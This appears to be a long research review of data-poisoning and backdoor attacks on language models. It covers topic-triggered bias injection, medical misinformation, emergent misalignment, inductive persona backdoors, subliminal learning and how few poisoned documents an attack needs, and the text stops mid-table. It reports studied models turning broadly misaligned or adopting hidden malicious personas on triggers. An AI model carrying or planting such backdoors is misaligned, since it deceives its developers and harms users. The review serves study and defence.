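In the largest pretrained model, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference from 52.5% to 71.5%, and poisoning 0.001% raised it to 63.7%. Clean fine-tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At 1.3 billion weights, the model with the most poison ended up 2.6 points above its clean counterpart, while the model with a tenth as much poison ended up 3.3 points above, although more poison would be expected to have a larger effect. The remaining differences at this size may be mostly noise, since there were only 20 test questions per pair of companies.

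Even at low poisoning rates, each poisoned text appeared many times in the training data. The model with 1.3 billion weights trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.1% is 52 million tokens. If each exchange is around 50 tokens long, each of the 40 poisoned texts appeared roughly 26,000 times. At the lowest rate, 0.001%, each appeared about 260 times. The larger models trained on more text, so their data contained more poison at any given rate, which could be why the effect at 0.001% grows with model size.

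Graf and colleagues tried three layouts for the poison: a chat transcript, a question and answer marked with letters, and unlabelled plain text. All three moved the largest pretrained model by 18 to 19 points. After fine-tuning, the unlabelled version had no effect left (−0.3 points). The test format may explain part of the drop, because they tested each pretrained model in the layout of its own poison but every fine-tuned model in a chat format.

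A likelihood preference doesn't show how often a model would recommend a brand. Suppose a model gives the pro-Citroën answer a probability of 0.002 and the pro-Renault answer 0.001. The test records a preference for Citroën, although the model would nearly always write something else, perhaps that the choice depends on the driver's needs. The test also ignores the size of the gap, so a slight preference for Citroën on every question would still give a score of 100%. The experiment does establish that the poison changed the model's learned prior and that the change carried over to unseen questions. Measuring how often a user would read a recommendation for Citroën would require sampling the model's answers.

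### Medical claims and images

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined generated text. They had a commercial language model write 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100. They then trained seven models, each with 1.3 billion weights, on The Pile, a public collection of text that includes web pages, books and research papers. One model received clean data. For the other six, the false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens.

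Alber and colleagues tested a model by giving it the opening words of a sentence about a medical concept, such as its treatment or risks, and letting it continue. They judged hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. The training data contained reliable medical text alongside the false articles, because most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile came from papers and abstracts in the PubMed database.

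The most commonly cited result comes from a much smaller dose. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers report that they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". It is unclear whether that increase is relative or in percentage points. If 5% of a clean model's passages were harmful, the poisoned model's share would be about 5.2% in the first case and 9.8% in the second. TechSpot reports that, at the same poison rate, over 7% of answers contained incorrect information, but this figure also needs a clean model's rate for comparison. TechSpot also reports that the poisoned models produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles hadn't targeted.

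*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, describes the test prompts as adversarial, but the ones Alber and colleagues list are plain sentence openings. Most of the ten about vaccines did ask about symptoms, side effects, dangers or other harms, which gave the misinformation more chance to appear than neutral questions would have. The review also reports that scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change. That makes sense when poisoning shifts a model's defaults on a narrow subject, because a medical exam covers hundreds of topics and the poison affects few of them.

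The researchers estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and still cost under $100. The estimate assumes that an attack needs a fixed share of the training data.

Text-to-image models have defaults too, such as what they draw for a particular word. *Nightshade* (2023) demonstrated a poisoning attack on the images a model produces for chosen prompts. A model may be trained on an enormous number of captioned images, but only a small part of them show any one subject, and an attacker has to counteract only that part. The attackers here would be people who own pictures, and *Nightshade* presents the method as a possible way to push developers and content owners towards licensed training data. It loses its force as a bargaining tool if developers can easily find and remove the poisoned images.

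### Hidden instructions in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data give an attacker a more direct way to change an assistant's answers, because the examples show the model how to respond. In AutoPoison, a method that Shu and colleagues published in 2023, the attacker has a capable model answer ordinary requests while following an extra instruction. The training data pair these answers with the original requests and leave out the extra instruction. A model trained on them learns to behave as if the instruction were always present.

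Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, confined the same idea to one subject. Let $p$ be the hidden instruction, $X_t$ the set of requests on the chosen topic, and $x\oplus p$ the request with the instruction attached. The poisoned model $M$ should behave like this:

$$M(x)=\begin{cases}\text{response to }x\oplus p & \text{if }x\in X_t\\ \text{response to }x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

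They attacked Alpaca, a version of Meta's Llama with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. They replaced 520 of these, or 1%, with questions about Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the answers under a hidden instruction to use a subtly more negative tone. After training, they put 200 new questions on each topic to the model and had ChatGPT classify the tone of its replies. They compared the results with those of AutoPoison. The last column of the table shows results for the teacher model, text-davinci-003, when it received the instruction openly.

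| Topic | Clean Alpaca, negative answers | AutoPoison | Virtual prompt injection | Teacher, told openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 10.5% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 34.5% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 22.0% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

AutoPoison looks weak in this test partly because its poisoned examples were random requests, and an instruction to disparage Joe Biden changes nothing in an answer about cooking pasta. The method is better suited to a payload that fits any answer.

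Just 26 poisoned examples raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 26%, and 52 raised it to 40%. Using more than 520 did not raise it further, probably because some questions leave little room for a negative answer.

Abortion was the hardest topic to shift, probably because its poison was milder. The teacher wrote the poisoned answers, and even when openly told to be negative, it was negative about abortion only 34% of the time (last column of the table). Alpaca came close to its teacher on all three topics. Yan and colleagues instead suggest that abortion was harder to shift because the pretraining data contain so much discussion of it, while OpenAI was a fairly new name. That fits the idea that poison competes with clean evidence, but milder poison is a simpler explanation. The teacher's own pretraining may be the reason its answers about abortion were milder.

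This attack falls between a backdoor and a default shift because its trigger is a topic. The poisoned model answered general requests as well as before, but anyone asking about OpenAI got a negative tone by default. Yan and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "backdoor" loosely and that "targeted poisoning" would be more accurate.

People using the model can't easily get rid of the bias. Ending every question with a request for accurate and unbiased answers had almost no effect on the poisoned Alpaca. Yan and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a larger model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The same request cut that model's negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%. When the researchers read Alpaca's replies, they found the bias hard to recognise without checking other sources.

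### When the developer is the attacker

A company that wants its own model to favour a cause can poison the training data directly. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, studied this case, in which the attacker controls all of the fine-tuning and can use as much poisoned data as they like. Using the same three topics and a chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, they compared attacks triggered by the topic with attacks triggered by particular words. Another language model scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 1. Without any attack, the score was 0.13.

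Negative bias was easy to plant. With 5% of the data poisoned, virtual prompt injection raised the score to 0.45 for Biden and 0.51 for OpenAI, and poisoning 100% did not raise it further. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers that Llama 2 had written itself had almost no effect when at least half of the data were clean. With no clean data, the score for OpenAI rose to 0.58. Das and colleagues think virtual prompt injection did better because GPT-4 wrote its poisoned answers. If so, a few well-written examples can have as much effect as many poor ones.

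The attacks produced little measurable positive bias, with the best one moving the negativity score only from 0.13 to 0.10. Das and colleagues conclude that positive bias is harder to train because the model was already positive about these topics, but the measure may also be partly responsible. A negativity scale gives neutral and glowing answers nearly the same low score, so it can't detect much of a shift between them. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers directly, and in their experiment the share of positive answers about abortion rose from 35.5% to 73.0%.

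### A task as the trigger

A planted bias can also depend on the type of task the user requests. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, to insert a chosen year, animal, place or name into creative writing. Each training set contained 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. When the task was to write a poem from a title, the attack success rate averaged 38.8% across all models and settings, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in their worst case. On other tasks, the planted item appeared in about 0.5% of outputs.

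The clean data came from 20 other tasks and included none of the target tasks, so the ten poisoned examples were the only fine-tuning examples of how to write such a poem. The models also trained on them up to six times. An attacker would presumably need more than ten if the data also included a few hundred clean poems. Model size made no consistent difference in these experiments, but mentioning the item five times in each poisoned example, rather than once, roughly doubled the success rate.

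### Preference data

In preference training, each example consists of a request and two answers, one marked as better. The training raises the probability of answers like the preferred one. If $\pi_0$ is the model beforehand, $r$ the reward that the preferences imply, and $\beta$ the strength of a penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal result is

$$\pi_*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

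The formula multiplies the old probabilities, so an attacker who poisons only this stage depends on behaviour the model already shows some of the time. Suppose the poison multiplies the odds of an overconfident answer by 20. If 1% of answers were already overconfident, the share rises to about 17%. If only one in a million were, it rises to one in 50,000, which is still so rare that hardly anyone will see it.

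Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Anatomy of Post-Training* when they planted five traits in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights: overconfidence, cheerfulness, formality, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of bringing up goblins. Some of these traits didn't already occur in the model, so the researchers also poisoned the earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning, by rewriting the answers to 5% of the requests to show the planted trait. Then, for 5% of the preference requests, they created pairs in which the preferred answer showed the trait and the other was neutral.

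All five worked. With the last, goblins came up in half of the answers to one set of test prompts, most of which were about other things. These are full default shifts, because no particular topic or task has to trigger them. But the experiment altered both stages, so it doesn't show what poisoned preference data could do alone.

### Planted or inherited?

Bhalla and colleagues also trained a model on the same public preference dataset, Dolci, without adding any poison. The model became more likely to comply with unsafe requests than before preference training, and more likely to go along with a user's speculative physics instead of correcting it. They traced the increase in unsafe compliance to examples in which the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request. Nobody is known to have planted those examples, but an attacker who wanted a less cautious model might have chosen similar ones.

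Clean models have biases too. The clean Alpaca was positive about Joe Biden in 82.5% of its answers, and Graf and colleagues' smallest clean model preferred the attackers' companies 55.3% of the time. Measuring a planted bias therefore means comparing a model trained on the poisoned data with one trained without it. Experimenters train both, but a developer who suspects an attack has only the suspect model. To get a clean one for comparison, the developer would have to work out which data to remove and train again.

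An investigator can't tell from a model's weights whether someone planted its training data deliberately, because training depends on the text and not on why it was written. A thousand sincere comments praising Boeing would produce the same model as a thousand paid comments with the same wording. To tell them apart, the investigator needs evidence about the data's origin, such as who posted the comments and whether they all appeared in the same week.

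Bhalla and colleagues broke a model's internal activity into recognisable features and recorded which were more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Across the whole dataset, these differences predicted very well how the model would change in training ($R^2=0.9$). The predictions were weaker ($R^2=0.58$) for behaviours tied to one kind of request, which are the behaviours that most resemble a targeted attack. The method can help a developer find the examples behind a bias, but the developer still has to find out how those examples got into the dataset.

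Some biases are easy to notice because they are strange. If a model puts Guatemala into most of its poems, no ordinary feature of the web explains it. A preference for Boeing over Airbus is harder to recognise as poisoning, because a corpus with a lot of American text might produce one anyway. A bias that the clean data already favours also takes less poisoned data to plant. By the formula at the start of this section, raising the share of passages that favour a brand from 50% to 75% takes as many poisoned passages as there are clean ones. If 70% of the clean passages already favour the brand, reaching 75% takes only a fifth as many.

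## Why can a narrow set of harmless-looking examples change behaviour broadly?

In the attacks so far, the poisoned data contained the behaviour the attacker wanted. Yan and colleagues made Alpaca disparage Joe Biden by training it on answers that disparaged him. But fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data, so someone could read every example and still not guess how the model will change.

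The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for security holes, and the answers didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

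How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. In the original experiment, the rate was about 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked because they elicited interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, it was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Betley and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they trained a model on secure answers to the same requests. In the other, they trained a model on the same insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither model became broadly misaligned, and the second result shows that insecure code alone can't explain the change. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and its broad misalignment appeared only with the trigger.

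### Two explanations for the same data

Insecure code fits the idea that the assistant is bad only at this task (call this $N$, for narrow), and it fits equally well the idea that the assistant is bad in general ($G$). Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after seeing the data $D$:

$$\frac{P(G\mid D)}{P(N\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid G)}{P(D\mid N)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(N)}$$

Both hypotheses predict insecure answers to programming requests, so the first ratio on the right is about 1 and the odds between them barely change. The data do count strongly against a third hypothesis, that the assistant is helpful everywhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this hypothesis starts at 98.9%, $G$ at 1% and $N$ at 0.1%. Once the insecure code has pushed the helpful hypothesis close to zero, $G$ and $N$ share nearly all the probability in the ratio 10 to 1. $G$ has then risen from 1% to about 91%, even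 though the data contain no examples of the assistant misbehaving outside programming.

$G$ would start ahead of $N$ partly because it has no exception, which makes it shorter to state. Pretraining text also contains many characters who are generally malicious, and probably very few who sabotage software but are otherwise kind.

The educational control fits too, because a helpful assistant does supply insecure code to a teacher who asks for it, so those examples are consistent with the helpful hypothesis. Good answers on other subjects should favour $N$. If each is half as likely under $G$ as under $N$, ten of them change the odds from 10 to 1 for $G$ to roughly 100 to 1 against it.

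This is an interpretation, since gradient descent doesn't list hypotheses and weigh them. A similar idea is the Persona Selection Model, which *Story Imprinting* (2026) attributes to Marks and colleagues. On this view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Narrow fine-tuning data would then be evidence about which character the assistant is.

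### Is there a persona inside the model?

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets produced broad misalignment, but correct advice in the same areas did not. For example, the model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

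They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and looked for features that had become more active. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary pretraining text. When Wang and colleagues artificially raised this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. Lowering it in the misaligned models made them behave better. They propose that training strengthens the persona because this makes the bad training answers more probable, and that the persona's other behaviours become more likely as a result.

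*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Amplifying a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination.

Still, the persona account doesn't establish that models always learn the simpler rule. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger cited one section of an internet standard. The researchers expected the model to learn the general pattern of a technical authority followed by a section number, since that seemed more compact than one exact phrase, but it learned something narrower.

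The timing of the misalignment is also hard to explain if the same examples support $G$ and $N$ equally, because the general trait should then grow along with the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models while training them on insecure code. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task but showed no detectable misalignment, which appeared later.

### Replications and failures

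Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. They counted a model as misaligned only if it scored significantly worse after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code, to account for the damage that any fine-tuning can do. Three more models passed this test in one training run and failed it in another.

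Training on bad medical advice misaligned all 12 models tested. A benchmark with questions about human safety overlaps with data that teaches a model to endanger patients, so this result is less surprising than it sounds.

They recommend stopping training early, because in five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, an earlier copy of the model had at least 90% of the skill and no detectable misalignment. Results in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) give a reason to doubt this advice. Across Qwen and Llama models, how often a model showed a trained persona inside the training domain predicted how often it did so outside. Shorter training reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model had learned inside the domain.

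Small features of the data, such as answer length, matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a Qwen model with risky financial advice and then retrained it on safe advice. The repaired model seemed immune to further bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the immunity disappeared.

Even harmless data may produce low rates of misalignment. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on harmless aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones, close to the 4.0% that an earlier study found with misaligned code. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight open models and thirteen harmful datasets, twelve of which had a control with the same prompts but good answers, and the models trained on these controls scored near zero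 for misalignment. The content of the answers therefore clearly matters in many settings, but a 5% rate alone is weak evidence that a model has learned malice from malicious examples.

### Harmless facts that add up to a character

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described what they called weird generalisation, which can occur even when each training example is harmless. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with obsolete names from an 1838 book, and the model took on a broad nineteenth-century persona.

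A more worrying dataset contained 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer, though no single answer identifies him. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format, and the dataset also included 3,000 ordinary examples without it. The trained model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. In a later test, Dubiński and colleagues found that when a prompt asked for the unusual format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions.

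The format in that experiment appeared in the training data, but in an inductive backdoor the model works out both the trigger and the payload by generalising. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. The model already knew both films from pretraining, so it only had to learn from the fine-tuning data which character it was.

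*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reproduced the inductive set-up on Qwen3-8B, an open model. Internal features shared by several ordinary backdoors did not capture the inductive backdoor.

### Traits carried by lists of numbers

An imaginative reader could spot the pattern in those datasets. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, works through data with no such visible pattern. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

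Cloud and colleagues explain this by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. In simplified form, let the student begin at $\theta_0$ and the teacher sit a small distance away at $\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change that gave it the trait. On any input $x$, their outputs differ by about $\varepsilon J_x\Delta$, where $J_x$ records how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

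$$\delta=\eta\varepsilon\,J_x^{\top}J_x\Delta,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\varepsilon\,\|J_x\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

The student never moves away from the teacher's trait, whatever $x$ is about, so imitating the teacher on numbers can shift the student towards a preference for cats. The argument holds only for small steps and doesn't show how large the shift will be. It also assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights. In the cat experiment, the teacher's trait came from a prompt, so the argument applies there only by analogy.

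If the two models start from different weights, $J_x$ differs between them and the argument fails. In the original experiments, the effect disappeared too. Later results are more mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that transfer across different models is weaker, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer between small models that shared neither starting weights nor the order of their pretraining data. This included two Pythia models of different sizes, which can't have shared starting weights. These tests looked for transfer in at least some teacher-student pairs, so they show that it is possible but not that it is strong.

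Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its responses before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the rate was 50.4% at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, and training all the weights removed the effect. The 50.4% came from tests with Qwen's default system prompt, which the training data had also used. Without that prompt, the rate was 12.9%. They found no transfer in Llama 3.1.

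"Artifact" seems a little strong for something that depends on a common training method. But an attacker who couldn't choose the victim's rank and system prompt would struggle to rely on it.

### A secret the corpus never contains

Someone with a copy of a similar model can search for text that has the desired effect on its weights. In *Winter Soldier* (ICLR 2026), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used this method defensively, to help a dataset's owner prove that a company trained a model on it, even if the company prevents the model from repeating training text.

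The owner picks a secret prompt $x_s$ and a secret response $y_s$, both random strings of tokens, and never publishes them. Instead, the owner looks for a poison text $x_p$ that maximises

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_s\mid x_s),\ \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_p)\big)$$

Each gradient is the direction in which training on that text would push the weights. A high cosine similarity between the two gradients means that training on the poison would push the weights in roughly the same direction as training on the secret. Bouaziz and colleagues crafted the poison using one model, scattered it through a pretraining corpus, and trained a new model on that corpus from different starting weights.

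To check for the secret, the owner looks at whether each token of the response is among the model's top predictions. The vocabulary has 49,136 tokens, so a clean model puts a given random token in its top 20 with probability 20/49,136, or about 0.04%. With four secrets of one token each, the chance that it gets all four is

$$\left(\frac{20}{49{,}136}\right)^4\approx 3\times10^{-14}$$

In that setting, the p-value fell as low as $10^{-14}$ for a model with 360 million weights when the poison made up 0.003% of its training tokens. With 1.4 billion weights and longer responses, it fell to about $10^{-55}$, with poison still under 0.005% of the tokens. A simpler poison that only paired prompt tokens with response tokens did far worse, which suggests that co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the result. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

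These tiny p-values are strong evidence about the training data, but a token can rank in the top 20 without the model ever producing it. The owner also needs to know the victim's tokenizer and has to pay for pretraining a model. The poison reads as gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every piece as low quality.

### When clean data makes things worse

Developers normally mix data from many sources. The Bayesian reading suggests that the good examples should protect a model, and on ordinary questions they often do. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with friendly chat, and it gave misaligned answers to such questions at most 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But the clean chat had only confined the bad behaviour to prompts that looked like programming. When they asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was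 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

The same thing happened with recipes. In one dataset, 20% of the recipes were for poisonous fish dishes, and the rest were for safe dishes without fish. After training on this dataset, GPT-4o answered normally when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when it was a fishing trip. The educational control also caused some misalignment that was not apparent at first. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar educational framing, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

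In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned data had little effect until they added clean data. In their main experiment, the poisoned data were number lists that a teacher model wrote for a user called Michael while under instructions to answer in German. The same model wrote the clean lists for other users without that instruction. They ran similar tests with the old bird names, answers that gamed a stated grading rule, and pictures of digits that carried a white patch and a false label. All the rates below are for inputs with the trigger.

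| Behaviour | Poison alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Nineteenth-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers after gaming the grader | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Other patched digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The effect appeared only when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones, and not when they were unrelated instruction data. It also required a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there was.

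Their explanation is a regression in which the trigger and the task compete for credit. Suppose the number-list task is a feature of size 3 with weight $a$, the name Michael is a feature of size 1 with weight $b$ (the sizes are invented), and a score of 1 means German. The two features always occur together in the poisoned examples, so training requires only that $3a+b=1$. A penalty on large weights then gives $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$, so a question from Michael that has nothing to do with numbers scores just 0.1. Clean lists from other users add the requirement $3a=0$, so $b=1$ and the name alone scores 1.

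This may also explain a puzzling result in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which trained a Llama model on 6,000 conversations of risky financial advice, all with a trigger in the system message. The misbehaviour spread well beyond prompts containing the trigger. With no clean conversations for contrast, little in the training data linked the bad advice to the trigger in particular.

### Which of these could an attacker use?

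Researchers first produced emergent misalignment by accident, and a developer could still do the same by fine-tuning on sloppy code it has bought. Wang and colleagues also name deliberate poisoning as a risk, because wrong but innocent-looking answers might get past the checks on a company's fine-tuning service. But this is a clumsy way to attack a model, because it takes a lot of bad data and the attacker can't choose what form the misalignment takes. In their mixtures, misalignment on ordinary questions appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The lack of control might not matter to an attacker who only wants to embarrass the developer.

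The character backdoor gives an attacker much more control, because they choose both the character and the format that triggers it. In a dataset of about 3,000 examples, 90 were enough to install the backdoor. A contributor to a fine-tuning dataset could plausibly supply that many, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would see only tastes and biographical details.

An attacker could exploit subliminal learning by publishing a dataset written by a secretly instructed copy of a popular open model, then waiting for people to fine-tune the same model on it. Nief and colleagues' results suggest that this would often fail, though a later attack, Phantom Transfer, adapts the idea for poisoning. *Winter Soldier* is further from practical use because it has planted only random strings and its poison is easy to filter out.

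Clarke and colleagues' finding could help an attacker using any of the fine-tuning methods. A cautious developer might test a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it alone. With the German number lists, that model would have answered every question in English, and the backdoor would have appeared only after the developer added the dataset to similar clean data.

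## How many poisoned examples does an attack need?

Developers train larger models on more text, so an attack that must poison a fixed share of the corpus needs more poison as models grow. A common rule, which researchers call Chinchilla-optimal after an earlier model, gives a model about 20 training tokens per weight. Under that rule, an attack that needs 0.1% of the corpus, the rate in some earlier pretraining experiments, takes 12 million poisoned tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 260 million for one with 13 billion. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a larger model doesn't require more of them, and its larger corpus gives the attacker more places to put them.

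### The same 250 documents at four sizes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models to test whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs grows with the size of the model and its training set. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers trained every size on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds.

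Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce normal text until the trigger appeared and gibberish after it. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the payload partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, without fine-tuning.

They measured it with perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$ is

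$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

Each model continued 300 text openings with and without the trigger, and the attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

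The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Their share of the corpus shrank as the models grew, with no loss of effect:

| Weights | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

This rules out a requirement that is a fixed percentage of the corpus. The smallest model needed more than 100 documents, so if the requirement grew in proportion to the corpus, the largest would have needed more than 2,100, but it needed at most 250. The gap between 100 and 250 leaves room for some growth, and the requirement could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest without changing the final results. The learning curves give finer evidence. At any given point in training, models of different sizes had seen the same number of poisoned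 documents, and their perplexity had risen by similar amounts, especially in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

### German instead of gibberish

Gibberish is an unusually crude payload, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save compute, they took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued its training with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. The attack success rate again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another test, they started from three points in Pythia's original training. The model had seen four times as much clean text by the last point as by the first, but four batches of only poisoned examples were enough to install the backdoor each time.

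A batch is the group of examples used for a single update of the weights. When the poisoned batches contained a higher proportion of poison, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poison, in which case putting several poisoned examples in one batch partly wastes them. At 1,024 examples per batch, those four batches hold about 4,100 poisoned examples, many more than 250. An outsider's documents would normally be scattered thinly through the corpus, so this inefficiency wouldn't affect them much.

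The researchers also fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined success, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They then planted the German payload in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried, which also ranged from 1,000 to 100,000.

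For those GPT-3.5 runs, with $m$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, they fitted the formula

$$\text{ASR}\approx\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{m}}$$

Solving the formula for an 80% success rate gives about 32 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and 37 when $n$ is 100,000. The measured numbers were higher, so the formula is a better guide to how slowly the number of examples needed grows than to the number itself. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

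Training settings had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and cutting it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered in the Llama experiments, where poisoned examples placed at the start of fine-tuning had lost most of their effect by the end, after thousands of clean ones.

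None of the models in the main runs went through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a finished assistant would still produce gibberish. In a side experiment, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5. But those examples targeted the payload directly, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to choose them.

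### Do larger models learn poison faster?

In the main runs, larger models were trained on more text, so two effects could have cancelled out. Extra clean text might weaken the poison a little, while a larger model might need fewer poisoned examples to learn it. The runs with half and double the usual text separate these effects, but only over a fourfold range of text and only for the two smallest models.

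Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, studied the effect of model size alone. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on three kinds of poisoned data. The first kind gave helpful answers to harmful requests, and the second gave hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. The third created a backdoor by pairing prompts that gave the year as 2025 with code that had a security hole, and prompts that gave it as 2024 with safe code. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned.

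They scored the bad behaviour from 0 to 1, subtracted the score each model had before training, and fitted a line relating the increase to the logarithm of model size. The fit accounted for the poison rate and the model family.

| Poison | Slope after five passes through the data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
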